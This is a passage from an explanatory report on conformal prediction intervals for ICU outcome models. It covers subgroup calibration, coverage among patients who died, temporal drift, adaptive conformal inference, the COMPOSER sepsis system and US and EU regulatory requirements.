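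This calculation includes the new patient. Her score is unknown, so the method tries every possible outcome, refits the regression with that outcome's score, and keeps the outcome if its score is no higher than her threshold. The regression treats her like the held-out patients, so the balance also applies to her. If she is a medical patient, her chance of coverage is at least 90 percent.

Coverage can also be too high. If the scores are continuous, the excess in a group is at most

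number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of patients).

With 1,000 held-out patients and five groups, the excess coverage in a group that contains 20 percent of patients is at most 2.5 percentage points. With 50 groups and a group that contains 5 percent of patients, the upper bound is 100 points, so it no longer rules out very wide intervals.

The same method protects against some covariate shifts. If a hospital differs from the source only in having a larger share of medical patients, the density ratio depends only on whether a patient is medical. Since coverage is 90 percent among medical patients and among the rest, it is 90 percent for any mix of the two. More generally, the guarantee holds for every density ratio of the same form as q(x). Weighted conformal prediction corrects for one shift, which the analyst must know or estimate, whereas this method handles a class of shifts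 without the analyst having to know which will occur. It does not protect against concept shift.

In the Alzheimer's study, the method of Gibbs and colleagues restored coverage in the subgroups that a single threshold had left undercovered. But Correia and Louizos note that an analyst has to specify the class of shifts in advance, and that the stronger guarantee can make prediction sets larger. If the class is very rich, the impossibility result applies again, because a threshold function with more parameters than there are held-out patients can match every score exactly, which makes every interval infinite. For such classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the function simple. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the method can estimate how far coverage will be off for a given shift.

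### Grouping ICU patients by a missing measurement

The most detailed test of calibration by patient group in intensive care is the September 2026 study by You and colleagues. They predicted in-hospital death for 106,488 patients at 82 eICU hospitals and for 58,879 MIMIC-IV patients in six care units of the Boston hospital. They grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, because outcomes may be easier or harder to predict for patients without it.

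They chose the measurement whose recording varied most between hospitals. In eICU this was urine output in half of the test runs and bicarbonate, a blood test, in the other half. They made the choice on hospitals that they used for nothing else, so it could not bias the thresholds. Training, threshold setting and testing also each used a separate set of hospitals.

Their main measure was the gap between actual coverage and 90 percent in whichever of the two groups was further off. The table gives average gaps in percentage points. The last column shows the results when they grouped patients into thirds by predicted risk instead.

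| Database and model | One threshold | Thresholds by measurement | Thresholds by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| eICU, boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Grouping by measurement reduced the gap in all six cases, by a median of 1.9 points. The improvement was clear in all but boosted trees in eICU, where only 1 percent of patients got a different prediction set and the confidence interval for the gain included zero. The small gain there came from less over-coverage, and coverage did not improve for the worse-covered group.

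Grouping by predicted risk did better in five of the six cases, even though the gaps were measured on the missing-data groups. Its advantage was larger when You and colleagues checked every measurement that was missing often enough, about 100 of them in eICU. For boosted trees, the worst gap was 11.6 points with thresholds by measurement and 2.0 with thresholds by risk, partly because the risk-based sets were larger, averaging 1.03 labels instead of 0.95. But risk groups carry no guarantee for patients who lack a given measurement, and their membership changes with every model update.

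You and colleagues also tried the method of Gibbs and colleagues on the boosted trees, with a threshold that depended on predicted risk and on how much of the record was missing. On samples of eICU patients, the worst gap across all measurements was 5.5 points, compared with 12.5 for thresholds set by measurement, but the gap for the chosen measurement was slightly larger (3.6 points instead of 3.1). Adding the chosen measurement to the threshold function reduced its gap to 2.5 points in eICU but raised it from 3.8 to 4.0 points in MIMIC-IV. The method ensures coverage for a group named in advance only when the test patients come from the same population as the held-out patients. Here, the test patients came from other hospitals or units.

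### Why the gains shrank within hospitals

These results pool all the test patients. Hospital staff want to know about their own patients, so You and colleagues also calculated the gap separately at each of 76 eICU hospitals and averaged the results. Thresholds by measurement now reduced the gap by only 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network. For boosted trees they increased it by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant (95 percent interval from a decrease of 0.02 to an increase of 0.47). In an earlier conference abstract, You and colleagues had reported that their method halved the largest gap in this dataset, but they did not mention results for single hospitals.

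Part of the discrepancy arises because opposite errors cancel in a pool. You and colleagues constructed an example with two hospitals and equal numbers of patients in every cell:

| Coverage with separate thresholds | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement recorded | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Measurement missing | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Both groups have exactly 90 percent coverage when the hospitals are combined, but within each hospital one group is 10 points below that target and the other is 10 points above it. Distribution shift doesn't explain the gaps, because the thresholds came from these same two hospitals. Group-wise calibration ensures only that each group's coverage averages 90 percent across the hospitals.

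Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. Suppose that two hospitals have 1,000 patients each. Urine output is missing for 100 patients at hospital A and 500 at hospital B. Two methods cover these patients as follows:

| Method | Hospital A (100 patients) | Hospital B (500 patients) | Pooled | Average of the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
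| 2 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Method 1 looks perfect in the pool, because five out of six patients in the group come from the hospital where it works well. When both hospitals count equally, Method 2 is better. You and colleagues prove that for each group

pooled error = average error across hospitals + covariance between the group's relative share and the error.

The average weights hospitals by their total number of patients, and the relative share is the group's share of a hospital's patients divided by the group's share of all patients. For Method 1, the average error is −4 points and the covariance is +4, so the pooled error is zero. If the group were equally common at every hospital, the covariance would be zero. This term needed particular attention in the study by You and colleagues, who deliberately chose measurements whose recording differs between hospitals.

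In the eICU data, weighting explained the reversal for boosted trees. Among hospitals with patients in both groups, setting thresholds by measurement reduced the pooled gap by 0.52 points, but increased it by 0.19 points once each hospital had the same weight for both groups. For the other two models, most of the lost gain came from cancellation, which reduced the benefit by 1.1 points for logistic regression and 0.6 points for the neural network.

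Chance may also make the benefit within hospitals look smaller than it is. With 200 patients in a group, the standard error of its coverage is about 2 points, as large as the differences under study. Sampling error inflates the measured gap for every method, especially one whose true gap is small. In simulations of their two-hospital example with 25 patients per cell, You and colleagues found that comparisons of pooled gaps favored the wrong method or tied 64 percent of the time. The within-hospital results show that a pooled improvement is poor evidence that thresholds by measurement help at a single hospital, but they don't prove that such thresholds are useless there.

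### Patients who died

Patients who died had the worst coverage in this study. With boosted trees and thresholds by measurement, overall coverage in eICU was 89.5 percent. Among survivors it was 97 percent, but only 16 percent of the patients who died had "dies" in their prediction set.

A coverage target of 90 percent can't prevent this when mortality is low. If overall coverage is C and mortality is m, coverage among deaths is at least

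1 − (1 − C)/m,

which is the value when every miss is a death. At 90 percent coverage and 20 percent mortality, at least half of the deaths are covered. At 10 percent mortality or less, the minimum is zero. Mortality in the eICU test data was between 8 and 11 percent.

Logistic regression and boosted trees ranked patients almost equally well (AUROC 0.879 and 0.884), but logistic regression covered 88.5 percent of deaths, so ranking ability doesn't explain the low coverage of deaths. The neural network covered 45 percent. In the study by You and colleagues, the logistic regression was trained to give deaths and survivors equal total weight, which raises all its predicted risks. The boosted trees had no such weighting and seldom predicted a risk above 50 percent. As a result, few patients got the label "dies".

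To test the effect of the risk level alone, You and colleagues multiplied the odds from the boosted trees by a constant and then reset the thresholds. Multiplying by 4 raised coverage among deaths from 16 to 59 percent, and dividing by 4 lowered it to 2 percent. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4 and 89.6 percent, and the AUROC did not change. Raising every risk increases the nonconformity scores of survivors and decreases those of deaths. An intercept update has the same effect, so a hospital that recalibrates its risks this way may change which patients are covered, even if it resets the threshold properly. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant leaves the prediction sets unchanged, because it preserves the order of the scores across both outcomes.

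### What it costs to cover them

A more direct solution is to set a separate threshold for each outcome, as in the sepsis mortality study by Yang, Chen and colleagues. The method compares the label "dies" with the scores of held-out patients who died, and "survives" with those of survivors. Vovk proved that each outcome then has its own coverage guarantee under exchangeability. The table shows the results for boosted trees in eICU:

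| Thresholds set by | Overall coverage | Coverage among deaths | Patients with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one threshold) | 89.5% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Recorded measurement | 89.5% | 16.1% | 0% |
| Predicted risk | 90.0% | 51.2% | 8% |
| Outcome | 89.7% | 90.3% | 25% |
| Predicted risk and outcome | 90.0% | 90.8% | 64% |

Setting thresholds by outcome covers mainly the expected deaths, although it appears to solve the problem with a moderate trade-off. Every death was covered among patients in the highest third of predicted risk, compared with 31 percent in the middle third and none in the lowest. Survivors had the opposite problem, with only 64 percent covered in the highest-risk third.

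You and colleagues therefore set six thresholds, one for each outcome in each third of predicted risk. Coverage was then close to 90 percent in all six groups, including 92 percent for deaths in the lowest-risk third, but 64 percent of patients got both labels. In MIMIC-IV, the same approach covered 91 percent of deaths and gave both labels to 61 percent of patients.

The lowest-risk third shows why so many patients get both labels. In each test run it contained between 23 and 60 deaths and more than 6,000 survivors. The model predicts a low risk for all of these patients and can't easily distinguish the few who will die. To include "dies" for nine in ten of those deaths, the method has to include it for a large share of the survivors, and it must also include "survives" for nine in ten survivors. If the model could not distinguish the two outcomes at all within this third, at least 80 percent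 of its patients would get both labels, the same figure as in Vovk's impossibility result.

For a patient with a half-percent risk of death, a set with both labels is correct but gives the doctor less information than the risk itself. The earlier method had 16 percent coverage, so a missing "dies" label is no evidence that a patient is safe. Better predictions would reduce both problems, but choosing different groups only moves the errors to other patients or adds more two-label sets.

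The thresholds for rare groups are also unreliable. Some thresholds for low-risk deaths were based on only 18 held-out patients, and coverage in this group ranged from 83 to 100 percent across test runs. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a more general method for overlapping groups defined by both patient data and outcome. Its bound on the coverage error is inversely proportional to the group's share of all patients, so it is too loose to be useful for a group as rare as low-risk deaths.

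### A language model that favors "dies"

The under-covered outcome is not always death. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, on MIMIC-III clinical notes for patients with acute kidney failure who had come through the emergency department. The model read each patient's notes from the first 24 hours and answered whether the patient was at risk of dying in the hospital. The researchers asked this question 30 times per patient and calculated nonconformity scores from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

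GPT-4o had no training for this task and answered "yes" far too often. It correctly identified 93 percent of the patients who died but only 13 percent of the survivors. With a single conformal threshold and a 90 percent target, the prediction sets had the following coverage:

| Patients | Coverage | Patients with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 99.7% | 54% |
| Survived | 81.1% | 80% |
| All | 90.4% | 67% |

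This pattern is the reverse of the one for boosted trees in eICU, but the cause is similar. Using one threshold for both outcomes favors whichever outcome the model tends to predict. About 94 percent of the survivors who got a single label got the wrong one.

The overall coverage of 90.4 percent also depends on an artificial mix of patients. Mortality in the full group was 19.3 percent, but Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues removed survivors until it was 50 percent. At the original mortality, the same prediction sets would have an overall coverage of about 85 percent if coverage for each outcome stayed the same. Separate thresholds for the two outcomes would remove this dependence on mortality but would not help the model recognize survivors, only about 1 percent of whom got the label "survives" alone.

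## How can a hospital check its intervals and keep them valid over time?

A hospital that knows the outcomes of some of its own patients can use them to reset the conformal threshold, q. It keeps the model and computes q by the ordinary rule from the model's errors on these held-out patients. If conditions at the hospital stay the same, future patients are exchangeable with the held-out ones, and average coverage returns to at least 90 percent. This works even under concept shift, because the new threshold does not depend on patients from the source hospital.

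Resetting the threshold doesn't make the model more accurate, so if its errors are 1.5 times as large as at the source, the intervals become 1.5 times as wide. If a model ranks patients no better than chance and 24 percent have the disease, as in Eniolade's experiment, more than half of the patients must be given both labels for coverage to reach 90 percent.

The new threshold also restores only the average, so covering deaths still requires a separate threshold for each outcome.

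### How many patients a check takes

A hospital can first count how often the inherited intervals contained the outcomes of local patients. It can then use those patients to reset the threshold, and check the new threshold on later patients. The check needs different patients because the threshold is chosen to cover about 90 percent of the patients used to set it. If the hospital also recalibrates the predicted risks, it should use other patients for that, since recalibration is part of training the model.

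The margin of error for a measured coverage c in n patients is about 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n). Estimating 90 percent coverage to within 2 percentage points therefore takes about 900 patients. If a tenth of them die, coverage among the 90 patients who died is known only to within about 6 points. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 9,000 patients in total, or nine years of admissions in a unit that treats 1,000 patients a year.

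Larger drops in coverage take fewer patients to detect. If coverage has fallen to 80 percent, a test on about 70 patients has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall to 85 percent equally reliably takes about 250. A hospital that repeats such a test every month on new patients has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year, so it needs a stricter cutoff.

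Length-of-stay intervals are harder to check because, at the end of a month, the patients whose stays are known are mostly those who left quickly. Checking only these patients will usually make coverage look too good. The hospital should follow everyone admitted in a given period until they have left. It can count a miss as soon as a patient's stay exceeds the upper end of the interval.

### How quickly models go out of date

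In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) measured change over time at the Boston hospital. They divided MIMIC-IV patients into four groups by year of admission and trained neural networks on the earliest group, admitted from 2008 to 2010. Four hours after ICU admission, the networks predicted death within a week, a further stay of more than three days, sepsis, and the start of invasive ventilation.

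Sepsis predictions worsened most, with AUROC down 0.090 by 2017–2019. Predictions of long stays also worsened more than those of death and ventilation. The table shows what the change would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if staff act on a predicted risk above 10 percent.

| Training years | Test years | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
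| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Retraining on data up to 2016 recovered part of the loss. Guo and colleagues also tried algorithms designed to learn relationships common to all years, and others that use up to 1,500 recent records without outcomes. Neither kind was consistently better than ordinary retraining. Rockenschaub and colleagues found much the same when they tried similar algorithms across databases.

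The study did not include prediction intervals, but its results for long stays suggest that intervals could become less reliable over time. The share of patients who stayed more than three further days rose from 28 percent in 2011–2013 to 35 percent in 2017–2019. If the model's predictions did not reflect this increase, intervals based on the earlier years would have missed more of the long stays.

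Some changes are abrupt, such as American hospitals' switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained mortality models on each year of MIMIC-IV data and tested them on every other year. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch, and the switch was associated with worse performance. Their models relied heavily on diagnosis and procedure codes, so a model that uses mainly vital signs and laboratory values might be less affected. MIMIC-IV's privacy protections also make the dates uncertain by up to a year.

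A hospital usually knows about such a switch beforehand and can start collecting new patients for the threshold on the day it happens. For gradual change, it can recompute the threshold regularly from its most recent patients. Using fewer patients keeps the threshold more current but makes its coverage vary more by chance. Suppose a unit admits 100 patients a month and the spread of the model's errors grows by 2 percent a month. A threshold based on the last 1,000 patients reflects errors that are on average five months old, and with normally distributed errors its coverage is about 86.5 percent. Using the last 300 patients raises coverage to about 89 percent, but also raises its standard deviation from 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points.

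### Adjusting the intervals after every patient

Adaptive conformal inference reacts to each outcome as it arrives. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. In ordinary conformal prediction the permitted error rate α is fixed, for example at 0.1. The adaptive method uses a working rate αₜ for patient t and sets the threshold so that it covers a share 1 − αₜ of the held-out errors. Once the outcome is known, it updates the rate:

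αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. The step size γ determines how strongly the method reacts. With a 90 percent target, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.1γ. Nine successes therefore offset one miss.

Here is a run for length of stay at a hospital where conditions have just changed. The held-out errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 days, and γ is 0.05:

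| Patient | Working rate αₜ | Interval | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ± 3.3 days | 5.0 days | Missed |
| 2 | 0.055 | ± 3.8 days | 1.2 days | Covered |
| 3 | 0.060 | ± 3.8 days | 4.5 days | Missed |
| 4 | 0.015 | ± 4.9 days | 2.0 days | Covered |
| 5 | 0.020 | ± 4.7 days | 6.1 days | Missed |
| 6 | −0.025 | Infinite | Any | Covered |

After three misses in five patients, the working rate is negative and the method gives the next few patients infinitely wide intervals. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, which makes such swings less likely but makes the method adapt more slowly.

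The method's guarantee needs no assumptions about the patients or the shift. A negative working rate produces an infinite interval, which can't miss, so the rate then has to rise. In the same way, a rate above 1 produces an empty interval, which always misses, and the rate has to fall. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T patients it equals its starting value plus γ × (αT − number of misses), and this can remain within such a narrow range only if the number of misses stays close to αT. Gibbs and Candès obtain the bound

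|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a 90 percent target and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T, so the bound guarantees average coverage within 2 points of the target only after about 9,000 patients. With γ = 0.05 it takes 950 patients, but the intervals are less stable. This is a worst-case bound, and average coverage will often get that close to the target sooner.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole data stream. Misses can cluster in one winter or among medical patients, as long as higher coverage elsewhere offsets them. A hospital could keep a separate working rate for patients who die, but with 100 deaths a year and the smaller step size, the same bound would take 90 years to guarantee average coverage within 2 percentage points of the target.

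Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the prices of 12 stocks. Its intervals for market volatility kept close to 90 percent coverage over two-year periods, while intervals with a fixed error rate failed badly at times, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They showed results for four stocks on which the fixed method had clearly failed, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

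A volatility forecast can be checked the next day, but a prediction of ICU length of stay can be checked only after the patient leaves, so outcomes for the longest stays arrive last. If stays suddenly become longer, the first outcomes to arrive still come from patients who left quickly, and their intervals mostly covered their actual stays. The update then narrows the intervals when it should widen them. The misses arrive later, all together. If 30 of 100 delayed outcomes are misses, a step size of 0.005 lowers the working rate from 0.1 to zero, where intervals may be infinite.

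Treatment also changes the outcomes that the method learns from. Suppose a patient's prediction set is {dies}, the staff intensify treatment and she survives. The method records a miss and widens later sets, although she might have died with ordinary care. If the staff instead withdraw treatment because of the prediction, her death counts as a correct prediction. The guarantee still holds for the recorded outcomes, but those outcomes no longer show how good the predictions would have been without the staff's response.

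### When the answer is "I don't know"

Valid intervals and prediction sets are useful only if staff know what to do with the uncertain ones. To cover deaths, a method may have to include both death and survival in the sets for most patients. None of the ICU studies of prediction sets described so far tested how doctors and nurses respond to uncertain sets.

The closest evidence comes from COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) and described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021). A neural network first condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers. A conformal test then compares this list with reference sets from septic and non-septic patients in the training data. If the patient resembles neither group closely enough, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate"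 instead of a prediction. Otherwise, a second network predicts whether sepsis will begin in the next 4 to 48 hours. The conformal test only checks whether the patient resembles those in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee how often the sepsis predictions are right.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on emergency and ICU patients at two academic centers. In the ICU data, it withheld 25 to 28 percent of predictions when sepsis was not approaching and 12 to 14 percent in the periods before sepsis. In a typical group of patients, about 1 percent of those with sepsis had every relevant prediction withheld.

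At the second center's ICU, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. But a similar share of each model's alarms were correct (24.3 and 23.0 percent), so COMPOSER may have raised fewer correct alarms as well as fewer false ones. The comparison also can't show how much withholding predictions helped, because the two models differ in other ways, including how they handle missing data.

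Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest distinguishing patients with too little data, who might need more laboratory tests, from those with unusual data. They also propose tracking the share of indeterminate results each week or month, and updating the model when it rises. A hospital can do the same with the share of two-label sets or the average interval width. It can calculate these figures without knowing outcomes, so they give an early warning, but they can't detect a concept shift that leaves the records unchanged.

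Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two UCSD emergency departments before and after they began using COMPOSER to alert nurses. They compared 5,065 septic patients from before the change with 1,152 from the five months after it. Hospital mortality after the change was 9.5 percent, compared with the 11.4 percent that a statistical model predicted from earlier trends. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

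The evidence for a survival benefit is weaker than the 1.9-point reduction suggests. Actual mortality before the introduction was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the benefit is an increase that the statistical model predicted but that never occurred. The reduction was significant at only one of the two sites. The study had no control group from the same period and did not examine whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics. It also can't show whether withholding uncertain predictions contributed to the result.

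Such studies of outcomes are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured effects on care or patients.

A later version of COMPOSER uses additional information when a prediction is uncertain. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), a language model processes the clinical notes of patients whose risk scores are close to the alarm threshold. It extracts signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and the system raises an alarm only if these signs support sepsis. In 754 emergency visits at UCSD in May and June 2024, this raised the share of correct alarms from 25 to 58 percent, while sensitivity stayed at 71 percent. The study did not measure effects on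 survival. The same approach could also suit two-label sets, since another source of information may resolve cases that the first model could not.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators require

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals. It lists discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples of what to measure, but doesn't mention the coverage of prediction intervals. It applies to papers, so it doesn't require hospitals to validate or monitor models. Following it also doesn't guarantee complete reporting. Wong and colleagues followed it in their study of Epic's sepsis model, but didn't give a calibration intercept or slope in the article.

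In the United States, the main question is whether a risk model counts as a medical device. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, software remains a regulated device if it predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to guide immediate escalation of care. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that helps with planning by estimating mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

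A mortality score computed once from the first day's data falls somewhere between these examples. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA also deleted a 2022 statement that software giving a risk score for a specific disease would not qualify for exemption. The guidance determines which software the FDA regulates but does not set a standard for the software's accuracy.

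A separate FDA draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains nonbinding recommendations on validating performance. The FDA has since asked for public comments, due December 1, 2025, on how to measure the performance of such devices in real use (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

In the United States, manufacturers can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for future changes to a device, then make those changes without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. A plan could in principle include resetting a conformal threshold at each hospital, which could make local updating easier.

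The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Manufacturers will have to monitor their systems in use, and hospitals will have to do so too, following the manufacturer's instructions. Manufacturers must also state accuracy figures, but the Act does not specify which measure to use, so it does not specifically require interval coverage.

These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. The new date for AI in medical devices and other products already covered by EU safety law is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, manufacturers mainly have to follow the EU's medical device rules, which require clinical evidence and surveillance after sale.

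None of these American or European rules appears to specifically require checking the coverage of prediction intervals at each hospital. Hospitals often skip even ordinary local validation. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without first testing them on their own patients.
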